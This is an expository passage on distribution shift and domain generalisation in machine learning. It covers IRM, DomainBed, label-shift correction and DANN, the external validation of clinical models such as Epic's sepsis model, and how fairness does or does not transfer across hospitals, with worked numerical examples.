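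Suppose a model h has an error of 6% in the source, the best joint model has errors of 2% in the source and 3% in the target, and half the divergence is 10 percentage points. The two models can disagree on at most 6 + 2 = 8% of the source, so they disagree on at most 8 + 10 = 18% of the target. Since the joint model is wrong on 3% of the target, h is wrong on at most 18 + 3 = 21% of it.

Ordinary training lowers the first term, and changing the representation can lower the second. To check whether it does, developers can train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, which requires no target labels. If the classifier's error rate on new cases is e, then 2(1 − 2e) approximates a divergence closely related to the second term. The result is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 1.6 when it is wrong 10% of the time.

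Measuring λ, or even showing that it is small, requires labels from the target, because two targets with identical inputs can have different outcomes. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) points out that removing the divergence entirely may therefore not be enough.

The bound also applies only to average error. A model could meet a limit of 21% and still be wrong about everyone in a group that makes up 5% of the target domain. Developers could apply the bound to that group alone, but they would need enough cases from the group to estimate the divergence.

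### No data from the target: invariant risk minimisation

Domain generalisation is learning from several labelled domains to predict in a new one that supplied no training data. Developers usually pool and shuffle the data from all the domains. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues argue in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) that shuffling discards information about which correlations are stable across domains.

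"Invariant Risk Minimization" gives the example of photographs of cows and camels from two countries, where 80% of cows stand on green pasture in the first and 90% in the second. If the same percentages of camels stand on sand, with the rest on pasture, and both animals are equally common, a green background multiplies the odds of a cow by 80/20 = 4 in the first country and 90/10 = 9 in the second. No single weight on the background is therefore right for both countries, whereas the animal's shape indicates its species equally well in each. The paper's method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), looks for a representation for which the same final layer is optimal in every training domain.

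Searching for such a representation directly is difficult, so the practical version uses a penalty. It multiplies the model's output Φ by a number w, fixed at 1, and measures how steeply the loss in each domain would change if w moved. Training minimises

Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + μ · (slope of R_e(w · Φ) at w = 1)² ],

where R_e is the average loss in domain e and μ sets the strength of the penalty.

A model that used only the background, trained on equal numbers of pictures from both countries, would give odds of 85 to 15 for the animal that usually appears with that background. That is too confident for the first country and not confident enough for the second. The slope of the loss with respect to the model's weight is +0.087 in the first country and −0.087 in the second. These slopes cancel in the average loss, so ordinary training leaves the weight unchanged, but the sum of their squares is positive.

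IRM can work only if the shortcut varies between the training domains. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which applies IRM to text, therefore constructs training sets in which the shortcuts differ in strength. A chest tube predicts a collapsed lung at every hospital, so IRM would not lead a model to discard it, and untreated patients would not benefit. When IRM succeeds, it helps with cases that contradict a shortcut, such as cows on beaches, which are often a minority. It does not supply missing information about a group that is merely scarce in the training data.

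### Why IRM can fail

Even shortcuts that vary between domains can combine into a feature that looks stable. Suppose two hospitals each have equal numbers of sick and healthy patients. A marker matches the diagnosis on 80% of scans at the first hospital and 90% at the second. Image brightness matches it on 90% at the first and 80% at the second, and the two cues are independent within each diagnosis. Now suppose a model only counts how many of the cues point to disease. When both do, the odds of disease are 4 × 9 = 36 to 1 at either hospital. When only one does, the odds are even at both.

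The same last layer is therefore optimal for both hospitals, so the penalty is zero even though the representation contains only shortcuts. The model that uses these shortcuts has an average logarithmic loss of 0.27, compared with 0.50 for a model that uses only a real sign of disease, which appears on 80% of scans from sick patients and 20% of scans from healthy ones. Both shortcuts might be useless at a third hospital.

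Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove a general version of this. They assume that some features have a fixed relation to the outcome, while d others relate to it differently in each domain. If the input is a linear mixture of all these features and the model is also linear, IRM finds the best predictor based on the stable features when there are more than d training domains. With d or fewer, it relies on the unstable features. Medical datasets may have too few domains for IRM to work, since hospitals may differ in hundreds of ways and few datasets cover that many hospitals.

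They also prove that in the non-linear case there is a model that nearly minimises the IRM objective and behaves almost exactly like the ideal predictor on the training domains. In a sufficiently different domain, it gives the same answers as a model trained to minimise average loss on nearly every example. If the shortcuts reverse there, its accuracy is close to zero. The penalty constrains the model only where there are training data, so a flexible model can satisfy it and still use the shortcuts elsewhere.

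These results assume unlimited data from each domain, and small samples make the problem worse. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, show that the practical version of IRM can miss the invariance even on very simple problems modelled on IRM's motivating examples. When it does, it can perform worse than average-loss training. They also describe this version as extremely fragile to sampling.

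### The DomainBed comparison

By 2020 researchers had proposed many other methods for unseen domains, but had tested them with different datasets, networks and ways of choosing settings. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced a common test called DomainBed. The researchers used it to compare average-loss training with eight specialised methods on seven image datasets, such as photographs and drawings of the same objects, or wild animals photographed at different places. They hid one domain at a time, trained on the rest and tried 20 random settings for each method. They repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks in all.

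The table shows average accuracy on the hidden domains. CORAL matches the mean and covariance of the representation across training domains, and DANN trains a representation from which another network cannot identify the domain. In the coloured digits, one of the seven datasets, colour predicts the label, but the strength and direction of the correlation vary between domains.

| Method | All datasets, settings chosen on training domains | All datasets, settings chosen on hidden domain | Coloured digits, settings chosen on training domains | Coloured digits, settings chosen on hidden domain |
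|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average-loss training | 67.0% | 68.9% | 52.0% | 58.5% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 69.2% | 51.8% | 70.2% |
| Group DRO | 65.5% | 68.4% | 52.0% | 61.2% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 69.1% | 51.7% | 57.6% |
| DANN | 66.4% | 68.2% | 51.5% | 58.3% |

No method beat average-loss training by more than one point on average, however the researchers chose the settings. Average-loss training also beat the best published results they found, probably because they used a larger network, strong data augmentation and careful tuning.

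The coloured digits are the exception, because IRM did much better on them when the researchers could use labelled data from the hidden domain to choose its settings. The advantage vanished when they used only the training domains, where relying on colour helps a model. Developers who know nothing about the target domain also have only the training domains to use. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore argue that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete.

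### Replies to DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had not ruled out improvement, and *SWAD* (2021) soon reported one. It averages a network's weights over many training steps to reach a flat minimum, a region where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. This beat existing methods on five benchmarks, and combining it with some of those methods improved the results further. SWAD does not try to identify stable features, so its success gives little support to methods that do.

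A different reply is that the benchmarks test the wrong thing. According to *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, average-loss training often performs best because, in many popular datasets, shortcuts don't change in ways that would harm it. Removing shortcuts therefore doesn't improve results on such data.

*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) tested specialised methods on medical data with artificial shortcuts. They beat average-loss training by a significant margin only when the shortcut was so strong that average-loss training relied on it completely and did worse than chance once it reversed. Even then, the specialised methods did poorly compared with a model trained on data without the shortcut. Better benchmarks would therefore show a larger advantage for these methods, but not one large enough to solve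 the problem.

Averages may also hide people who would benefit from a different model. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* searched the target data of widely used benchmarks and found coherent subsets where the usual link between source and target accuracy does not hold. The model with the best overall score could be a poor choice for the people in such a subset, and DomainBed's averages would not reveal this.

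### Comparisons in 2025 and 2026

Later results still depend heavily on the network and the task. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) lists average accuracy on four DomainBed datasets. With the network that DomainBed used, average-loss training scores 59.8% and the best specialised method listed scores 61.9%. Average-loss training on a newer network also scores 61.9%. The newer network did better on three of the datasets but 5 points worse on the wild-animal dataset.

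IRM scores 38.7% on the wild animals in that table, compared with 47.9% in DomainBed, while average-loss training scores 47.2% in both. Tuning can evidently affect accuracy more than the choice of method does.

*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) presents a new method that beat competing methods by an average of 2.1 to 4.2 points on three datasets with the representation frozen. In one test where the researchers fine-tuned the whole network instead, the new method scored 95.0%, compared with 95.1% for average-loss training and 95.2% for IRM.

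Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, trained 7,402 networks on tasks that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They call the gains from specialised methods marginal. That fits their sentiment task, where the best method scored 66.6% and average-loss training 65.6%, but not their other results. The best method for each task beat average-loss training by 5 points at recognising actions in kitchen videos with sound, and by 8 points at diagnosing faults in motors. However, it is hard to know which method to use, because the best one on the kitchen videos came last on the motors, below average-loss training.

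Some medical results are more favourable. *PhaseAT* (2026) reports 85.7% accuracy on tissue slides from other hospitals, compared with 77.9% for average-loss training and about 81–82% for recent specialised methods. It treats each image as a sum of waves and trains the network to give stable answers when the waves' phases (their positions) change. The results suggest that this makes the network rely less on the stain and texture typical of one hospital. On retinal images, *Semantic Data Augmentation Enhanced Invariant Risk Minimization for Medical Image Domain Generalization* (2025) found that IRM improved significantly on average-loss training. Both papers propose new methods, and DomainBed showed how much the baseline's tuning can affect such comparisons.

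The older benchmarks may no longer test large pretrained models on unseen domains. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) finds these benchmarks too easy for CLIP, possibly because CLIP's training data already covered them. Mayilvahanan and colleagues raise the same concern about web-scale datasets in general.

### Unlabelled inputs: correcting for prevalence

A developer who has inputs from the target domain can do more if the kind of shift is known. If only prevalence has changed, the developer can calculate the new prevalence from the share of cases that a classifier flags, as in the flu example. The classifier in that example had a sensitivity of 0.8 (it flagged 80% of the sick) and a specificity of 0.9 (it cleared 90% of the healthy). If a classifier with the same rates flags 17% of patients at a new hospital, the prevalence there is (0.17 − 0.1)/(0.8 − 0.1) = 0.07/0.7 = 10%.

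The developer can then correct individual scores. Suppose a model trained on data in which half the patients were sick gives someone a well-calibrated score of 0.80. The odds that this patient is sick are 4 to 1, and since they started out even, the patient's symptoms must have multiplied them by 4. If only 10% of patients in the new population are sick, the odds start at 1 to 9, so the same symptoms raise them to 4 to 9, a probability of about 0.31. A doctor who treats patients when the probability of illness is above 50% would no longer treat this one.

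*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) extends the estimate to any number of outcomes by using the confusion matrix, which records how often each true outcome receives each prediction. If the matrix is invertible, the estimate approaches the true prevalence as the samples grow, even if the classifier is inaccurate or badly calibrated. For two outcomes, an invertible matrix means that the classifier flags the sick and the healthy at different rates.

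The estimate is still noisy when the classifier is weak. With 1,000 target patients, the estimate of 10% has a margin of error of about 3 points. If sensitivity and specificity were both 0.55, the calculation would divide by 0.1 instead of 0.7, and the margin would be about 30 points.

The method assumes that sick patients look the same in source and target, and that healthy patients do too. Suppose the new hospital's scanner makes healthy patients look slightly sicker, which lowers the classifier's specificity there to 0.85. The classifier then flags 21.5% of patients, and the developer, still assuming a specificity of 0.9, estimates a prevalence of 16% when the true prevalence is 10%.

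The correction can also be right for the target population as a whole but wrong for every group in it. Suppose 90% of the target patients belong to group A, with a prevalence of 8%, and 10% belong to group B, with a prevalence of 28%. The overall prevalence is 10%, so the correction changes an original score of 0.80 to 31% for patients in both groups. The correct probabilities are 26% for A and 61% for B. Estimating prevalence separately for each group would fix this, but a sample of 1,000 patients would include only 100 from B, and the estimate of 28% would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

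### Making source and target indistinguishable

When more than prevalence has changed, developers can try to remove the difference between source and target from the model's representation of the data. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) describes a network for doing this, called DANN. A feature extractor turns each input into a representation. From that representation, a label predictor predicts the outcome, and a domain classifier predicts whether the input came from the source or the target.

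At each training step, the network receives labelled source examples and unlabelled target examples. The label predictor learns from the source examples only, while the domain classifier learns from both. Training adjusts the feature extractor to lower the label predictor's loss and raise the domain classifier's loss. A gradient reversal layer between the extractor and the domain classifier makes this possible. It passes the representation forward unchanged, then multiplies the gradient that comes back by a negative number. After training, the developer discards the domain classifier.

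If the domain classifier does no better than chance, the second term of the bound should be small. Ganin and colleagues reported that their method outperformed earlier ones on product reviews and several image tasks. But the method does not control λ and can increase it.

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give an example with a single input x. Source inputs lie between −1 and 0, and the upper half are positive. Target inputs lie between 1 and 2, and the lower half are positive. The rule "positive between −½ and 1½" is right in both domains, so λ is zero. If a representation adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input, both domains fill the range from 0 to 1 in the same way and can't be told apart. But the upper half of that range is positive in the source and negative in the target, and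 the lower half is the reverse. The source and target errors of any model that uses this representation therefore add up to 100%, so a model that is right on every source input is wrong on every target input.

Differences in prevalence cause a similar problem. If half the source patients and 10% of the target patients are sick, and the representations match perfectly, any model flags the same share of patients in both. A model that makes no mistakes in the source flags 50% of the target, so at least 40% of target patients get a false alarm. For partial alignment, Zhao and colleagues prove that

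ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ · [D(Y_S, Y_T) − D(Z_S, Z_T)]²

whenever the difference in brackets is not negative. D is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a measure of how different two distributions are, applied to the outcomes Y and the representations Z. Bringing the representations closer together raises this minimum error. In the example it gives only about 7%, so the true minimum can be much higher.

They also trained DANN to transfer between three collections of digits that contained each digit in different proportions. Accuracy on the target rose quickly at first and then declined, although accuracy on the source kept rising. A developer without target labels would not know when to stop training. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites evidence that the best joint error was much higher with DANN's representation than with an ordinary pretrained network's, which is consistent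 with a rise in λ.

*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls methods that match representations across whole populations fundamentally flawed when prevalence differs between source and target. It instead matches representations within each outcome class, so sick patients in the target should resemble sick patients in the source. This allows prevalence to differ, but the developer has to infer which target patients are sick.

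Alignment may also remove useful information. In the example of the two towns, age was both the best predictor of hip fractures and the biggest difference between the retirement town and the town of young families. A representation that contained no information about which town a patient came from would have to lose much of the information about the patient's age. Arjovsky and colleagues make the same objection, noting that the distribution of a true cause can differ between domains.

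Alignment can also harm small groups. If a group makes up 5% of the source and 50% of the target, perfect alignment has to match many of its target members with source members of other groups, whether or not they have the same symptoms. If a group makes up only 2% of the target, aligning it badly barely changes the domain classifier's loss, so training mostly fits the majority. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports that methods like DANN often align shortcuts such as background or gender instead of core features. In its tests with strong shortcuts and few target inputs, some adaptation methods did worse than training that minimizes average loss.

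### Adapting a model while it is in use

Test-time adaptation adjusts a trained model using the unlabelled cases it receives, often without access to the original training data. One common approach recalculates the averages that a network uses to normalise its inputs or internal features. If a hospital's new machine reads cholesterol 20 points too high, subtracting the rise in the average removes the error. But if the hospital's patients have higher cholesterol, the same adjustment hides their higher risk.

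Subtracting the average shift from every reading can also harm a minority whose readings were already correct. Suppose 90% of patients are measured on a new machine that reads 20 points too high, 10% are measured on an old one that reads correctly, and the patients are otherwise alike. The average rises by 18 points, so subtracting 18 from every reading leaves the majority's readings 2 points too high and makes the minority's 18 points too low. Using a separate average for each machine would prevent this, if the hospital records which machine took each reading.

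Another approach makes the model more confident in its own predictions, or treats them as labels and trains on them. This may help when most predictions are right. But if the model systematically misses a disease in one group, it will learn from its own missed diagnoses. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* describes this problem in adaptation methods that use predicted labels. Shortcuts produce wrong labels, and training on them spreads the errors. Without some target labels, a developer can't tell whether an adjustment has corrected a mistake or reinforced it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz considered adaptation at test time promising in 2020, but did not include it in DomainBed.

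### A few labelled cases from the target

Local recalibration keeps the model and adjusts its probabilities using local outcomes. A standard version fits two numbers, a and b:

log-odds(new) = a + b · log-odds(old).

The prevalence correction is a special case, with b = 1 and a = ln(1/9), or about −2.2. With local labels, the developer can estimate a and b without assuming that only prevalence has changed. If 31 of 100 local patients with scores near 0.80 are sick, the right probability for such patients is about 31%, give or take 9 points, whatever the reason for the change.

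Recalibration with a positive b never changes the order in which a model ranks patients, so it cannot help if the model has missed an important sign. It also fits the average across all patients, which can be wrong for a particular group. In the example with groups A and B, exactly 31% of all patients with a score of 0.80 are sick, so a single adjustment would look perfectly calibrated overall but underestimate the risk in B by half. A separate adjustment for B would correct this, given enough labelled cases from the group.

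Fine-tuning changes the model itself, either in the last layer or throughout. It can therefore learn a new relation between inputs and outcomes, but a few local cases may be too few to learn it reliably. Ben-David and colleagues analyse a compromise in which training minimises

α · (target error) + (1 − α) · (source error).

Their example is a spam filter for a new user who has marked only a few messages. The filter would learn from those messages alone if α = 1 and ignore them if α = 0. They prove that this mixed error differs from the target error by at most (1 − α) · (½ · d + λ). In the earlier example, where half the divergence was 10 points and λ was 5, the difference is at most 7.5 points for α = 0.5 and 3 points for α = 0.8. A larger α brings the training objective closer to the target error but also makes it noisier, because it depends more on the few target labels. The best value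 therefore rises with the number of target labels and with the distance between the domains. In their tests on classifying the sentiment of reviews, intermediate values did better than using only one domain or counting every example equally.

Plentiful labelled data from the target domain can improve accuracy far more than a better method for unseen domains. In Dong and colleagues' comparison, networks trained on target data diagnosed motor faults with 99.9% accuracy, while the best specialised method without target data reached 78.2%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz similarly argue that, although some benchmarks train models on photographs and test them on cartoons, anyone who really wanted to classify cartoons would find it easiest to label a small set of them.

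Labelling target patients at random mostly benefits the majority group, because most of the patients sampled belong to it. If group A makes up 90% of a hospital's patients and group B 10%, 200 random labels include only about 20 from B. Labelling 100 patients from each group would cut the margin of error for B by more than half and widen the margin for A by about a third. The developer would then need to weight the groups by their true shares to estimate results for the whole hospital.

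## Whether accuracy and fairness carry over to new places

Many hospitals install prediction models developed elsewhere, often without testing them on their own patients. External validation means testing a model on data from a site or population that was not used to develop it. Accuracy is usually lower in these tests, though the drop ranges from trivial to large enough to remove most of the model's usefulness. A model's fairness at a new site is even harder to predict from the original data than its accuracy.

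### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose software more than half of US hospitals use, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. This model, described earlier, used doctors' antibiotic orders as an input. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76–0.83. In 2021, researchers reported an AUC of 0.63 after testing it on about 38,000 hospital stays in Michigan, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model raised alerts in 18% of the stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis.

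Distribution shift may explain only part of that drop, because the two teams measured different things. Epic's developers identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to that of US health agencies and left out scores that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition.

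Measured sensitivity also depends on the time window. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) tested the first version in two county emergency departments. An alert appeared in 2,253 of the 5,433 visits with sepsis, or 41%, but the model's sensitivity within a six-hour window was only 14.7%. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUCs across published tests of this version range from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

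Some of this variation comes from the patients. In *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, Malcom describes a comparison of nine hospitals in which the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. Sepsis may be harder to distinguish from other problems in people who are already very sick, which would make the model least helpful in the hospitals with the most cases.

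Epic released a second version in 2022, and 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it through 227,091 patient visits in four US health systems. In each system they set the threshold at the score that caught 60% of sepsis cases:

| Health system | Patients with sepsis | AUC | Threshold needed | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
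|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory (Atlanta) | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The first version had AUCs of 0.65–0.84 at the same sites. But all four systems had fine-tuned the second version on their own past patients, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the new model and how much from local data.

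The thresholds vary too much for any single one to suit every hospital. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. The 60% figure also excludes some patients. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour for patients without a blood count, and they excluded anyone who developed sepsis before the model could give a usable score. This removed 30% of all sepsis cases in Michigan, so catching 60% of the rest means catching about 42% of the total.

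The model may also influence the outcome it predicts. Wong and colleagues counted an infection as suspected only if staff ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. An alert can prompt staff to do both, which makes the alert look correct. The effect is probably small, because sepsis rates didn't change noticeably after the second version went into use, but the hospitals had already been responding to alerts from the first version.

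### How much accuracy models usually lose

Suleman and colleagues searched for radiology studies from 2022 to mid-2025 that reported both internal and external tests. They screened 318 records and rejected 211 for lack of external validation. Only six studies met all their criteria. The median drop in AUC from internal to external tests was about 0.03. Suleman and colleagues describe specificity as the main loss, but their table shows it falling sharply in one study, barely changing in another and rising in two.

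The specificity of a model that detects neck fractures fell from 94% in internal testing to 70% on older trauma patients, while its sensitivity stayed at about 85%. If 5% of patients had a fracture, a positive result would be right 43% of the time at 94% specificity and 13% of the time at 70%. However, the external test included only 50 patients without a fracture, so the 70% figure has a margin of error of about 13 points. In a larger review of 86 algorithms that Suleman and colleagues cite, 81% of the algorithms did worse on external data, and nearly a quarter lost at least 0.10 in AUC.

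The typical loss of accuracy in new places is a poor guide to how a model will perform at any particular hospital. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia* pools tests of models that predict pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy. Average sensitivity, the share of cases a model catches, was 0.81 in the main analysis and 0.68 in external tests of seven models. The 95% prediction interval, which estimates the range of results at a new site, ran from 0.25 to 0.94, so a clinic that installed such a model might miss anywhere from 6% to 75% of cases. The average AUC in the external tests was 0.91, which suggests that the models ranked patients by risk fairly well in new places but that their thresholds for flagging patients transferred badly.

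### When the better model at home is also better elsewhere

A hospital choosing between two models may care less about how much accuracy each will lose than about which will be better after the move. Miller and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, compared many models on shifts that included new photographs, satellite images and wild animals. Target accuracy was close to a straight-line function of source accuracy after rescaling:

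Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) ≈ a + b · Φ⁻¹(source accuracy).

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. It stretches differences near 100%, so that going from 98% to 99% counts as much as going from 50% to 61%. The pattern held across network designs, amounts of data and lengths of training, though it was weaker for tissue slides from different hospitals. Models on the line keep the same ranking on the new data, but every one of them could lose 20 points of accuracy.

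In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney and colleagues (2022) showed that models with higher source accuracy can have lower target accuracy on real datasets. They argue that earlier studies could miss this if they kept only models with high source accuracy, because that would exclude models with lower source accuracy but higher target accuracy.

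*Accuracy on the wrong line* found the reversal in satellite images as well as in coloured digits with many wrong labels. The reversal depended on training the networks until they fitted the wrong labels. When the researchers stopped training earlier, source and target accuracy rose together again.

Source and target accuracy can be positively related overall but negatively related for part of the target population. Suppose a shortcut still works for 70% of target cases but misleads models on the other 30%. Model 1 is right on 75% of the first group and 60% of the second. Model 2 relies more on the shortcut and is right on 90% and 40%. Overall accuracy is 70.5% for model 1 and 75% for model 2. If model 2 also scores higher on the source, the pair fits the usual "accuracy on the line" pattern, even though model 1 is more accurate for 30% of the target population.

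*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025) presents OODSelect, a method for finding examples on which a model's learned shortcut fails, without knowing the shortcut in advance. The method takes each model's accuracy on the source data and a record of which target examples it got right. It then uses gradient descent to select target examples on which models with higher source accuracy tend to have lower target accuracy. In some standard benchmarks, the selected examples made up over half of the test data. A search like this can also pick out chance patterns, so the result is convincing only if it holds for models not used in the search, or if the selected examples have something recognisable in common.

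### Fairness in 3,456 chest X-ray models

In *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023), Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested whether fairness transfers as reliably as accuracy. The final version appeared in 2024 as *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. The researchers trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, covering four diagnostic labels, four ways of grouping patients (by age, race, sex, or sex and race together), six training methods, 12 settings and three random seeds. The methods included average-loss training, group DRO and DANN, which they used to hide a patient's group instead of the hospital.

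The fairness gap was the difference between two groups in how often the model missed a disease or, for the label "no finding", how often it wrongly declared sick patients healthy. When models were trained to minimize average loss, the gap between age groups reached 30 percentage points. Several other training methods nearly closed such gaps in the Boston data with little reduction in AUC. But for "no finding", models with smaller gaps in error rates tended to have larger differences in calibration between groups.

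The researchers then tested the models on five collections from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. For all 16 combinations of label and grouping, models with a higher AUC in Boston also tended to have a higher AUC elsewhere. The fairness gaps were much less consistent. The correlation between a model's gap in Boston and its gap elsewhere was 0.98 for fluid around the lungs and age, but −0.50 for collapsed lungs and the combination of sex and race. It was positive but below 0.5 in three of the 16 combinations and negative in five. In those five, a developer who picked the fairest model in Boston would tend to get one of the less fair models elsewhere.

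Part of this contrast may come from how the two are measured. AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients, while the fairness gap also depends on the threshold. Suppose sick women's scores are spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.9 and the threshold is 0.5, so the model misses 20% of them. If a new scanner lowers every woman's score by 0.1, the ranking among women stays the same, but the model misses 40% of the sick ones. The gap is also noisier than an overall AUC because it is the difference between two estimates, each from a smaller group. Noise could weaken the correlations, but it wouldn't by itself make them consistently negative.

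The researchers also compared eight rules for choosing a model using only Boston data. They considered only models with nearly the best AUC, and judged each rule by how much the chosen model's gap in the target exceeded the smallest gap available there, averaged over 42 combinations of target, label and grouping. Choosing the model whose representation contained the least information about the patient's group, as measured by a probe, worked better than choosing the model with the smallest gap in Boston. Of the six training methods, DANN had the smallest excess gap. The study reports p-values as small as 10⁻¹¹⁷ for these comparisons, but the 42 combinations reuse the same training images and the same five collections, so the evidence is weaker than those p-values suggest.

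Later results don't all support choosing models this way. In Gupta and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, the models that encoded race least strongly had the largest gaps, so it is doubtful that the approach works in general. Moroianu and colleagues' results with generated X-rays fit the main finding better. Their method narrowed the gap between groups defined by sex and age in Boston but widened it in Spain.

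Yang and colleagues also caution against removing demographic information that has a causal role in the disease, and against equalising error rates by making a model worse for everyone. They add that even a fair model doesn't guarantee fair outcomes for patients. Race was available for only one of the five outside collections, so the results on race are based on much less evidence than those on age and sex.

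### Splitting the gap in a new hospital

A model can become unfair in a new place because it was already unfair, or because the move harms one group more than another. Let L(g, S) and L(g, T) be its error rates for group g in the source and the target. For groups 1 and 2,

L(1, T) − L(2, T) = [L(1, S) − L(2, S)] + [L(1, T) − L(1, S)] − [L(2, T) − L(2, S)].

The error gap between two groups is group 1's error minus group 2's. The gap in a new place equals the gap in the original place, plus the rise in group 1's error, minus the rise in group 2's. This is an identity, so it holds for any model and any shift.

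Yang and colleagues apply it to a model trained in California to recognise X-rays with no finding, then tested in Boston. In California, the share of sick patients whom the model wrongly declared healthy was 0.1 percentage points higher for women than for men. In Boston it rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, so the gap became

0.1 + 3.9 − 0.8 = 3.2 points.

(The study prints the first figure as −0.1, apparently subtracting women's rate from men's, but it uses the opposite order for the other figures.) Almost all of the gap came from the move, and correcting the model in California could have removed at most a tenth of a point.

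The terms can also cancel. Suppose a model misses 10% of sick men and 15% of sick women in the source, and a poor scanner in the target raises these figures by 8 and 3 points. The model then misses 18% of both groups, so the gap closes even though the model has become less accurate for sick men and sick women alike. A hospital therefore needs to know each group's error rate as well as the difference between them.

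### Which shifts preserve fairness

The identity measures unequal deterioration but doesn't explain its cause. *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff et al., 2022) uses causal diagrams to describe which parts of the data a change of site affects. Whether fairness transfers depends on which parts are affected and on the definition of fairness.

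Equalised odds depends on how often the model flags sick and healthy people in each group. The model's prediction is a function of the input X, so these rates stay the same if

P(X given Y, G)

is the same in both places. The new hospital may have more women, or more disease among women, as long as sick women there produce the same range of images as before, and likewise for healthy women and for men. A new scanner can break this condition. So can a change in when people see a doctor.

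Suppose a model catches 95% of advanced cases and 60% of early ones, in both men and women. In the source, half of the sick men and half of the sick women have advanced disease, so it catches 77.5% of both. In the target, 80% of sick men but only 20% of sick women have advanced disease, so it catches 88% of the men and 67% of the women. The detection rate at each stage is still the same for both sexes, but the overall rates now differ by 21 points.

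Calibration carries over under a different condition. Suppose a risk score of 30% for a disease covers equal numbers of younger people with a true risk of 10% and older people with a true risk of 50%. If 80% of the people with that score in a new hospital are older, 42% of them will have the disease, even though the risk at each age hasn't changed. Calibration within each group would have carried over if the model had given the two ages separate, correct probabilities. Carrying it over also requires P(Y given X, G) to stay the same.

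Schrouff and colleagues use tests of conditional independence to find out which condition fails. For equalised odds, a hospital could take X-rays of sick women from both sites and check whether a classifier can predict which site each came from. If it can, the diagnostic model may behave differently at the two sites, but only if that model responds to whatever distinguishes the images. The tests need patients at both sites whose diagnoses and demographic groups are recorded. In dermatology and health records, the researchers found real shifts that were more complex than much of the literature assumes.

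Yang and colleagues also tested for shifts between sites and found significant differences in disease prevalence and in the images from particular groups. These tests don't show whether fairness should transfer, because a group's images can change merely because more of its members are ill. The researchers separately balanced the Boston test set so that each combination of age and race had the same prevalence. Some gaps between groups shrank, but significant ones remained, so differences in prevalence weren't the only cause.

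### Why scores for each group can mislead

In the example with early and advanced disease, an auditor at the new hospital would find that the model catches 88% of sick men and 67% of sick women. The gap leaves more women undiagnosed, but the model's difficulty is with early disease in either sex. An auditor who concluded that the model needed more training images of women might spend money on the wrong problem.

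Pfohl and colleagues (2025) studied disaggregated evaluations, which measure a model's performance separately for each group. They argue that equal performance is an unreliable test of fairness even when the data represent each population accurately. If the populations differ in how hard their cases are, a model can perform unequally across groups while treating similar people the same. They recommend stating causal assumptions and adjusting for the relevant differences. In the example, an auditor who weighted the women's cases to match the men's mix of stages would find a sensitivity of 88% for both groups. The unweighted gap is still the right figure for counting how many women the model will miss.

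The adjustment fails if the data leave out relevant patients. Suppose doctors at the new hospital test men at every stage of the disease but test women only when it is advanced. The records then contain no early cases in women, and the model's measured sensitivity is 95% for women and 88% for men. An auditor would conclude that the model favours women, although it catches only 67% of all sick women. Weighting cannot correct this because there are no early cases in women to weight. Pfohl and colleagues therefore warn that under this kind of selection, both scores by group and tests of conditional independence may be invalid without explicit assumptions about who is missing.

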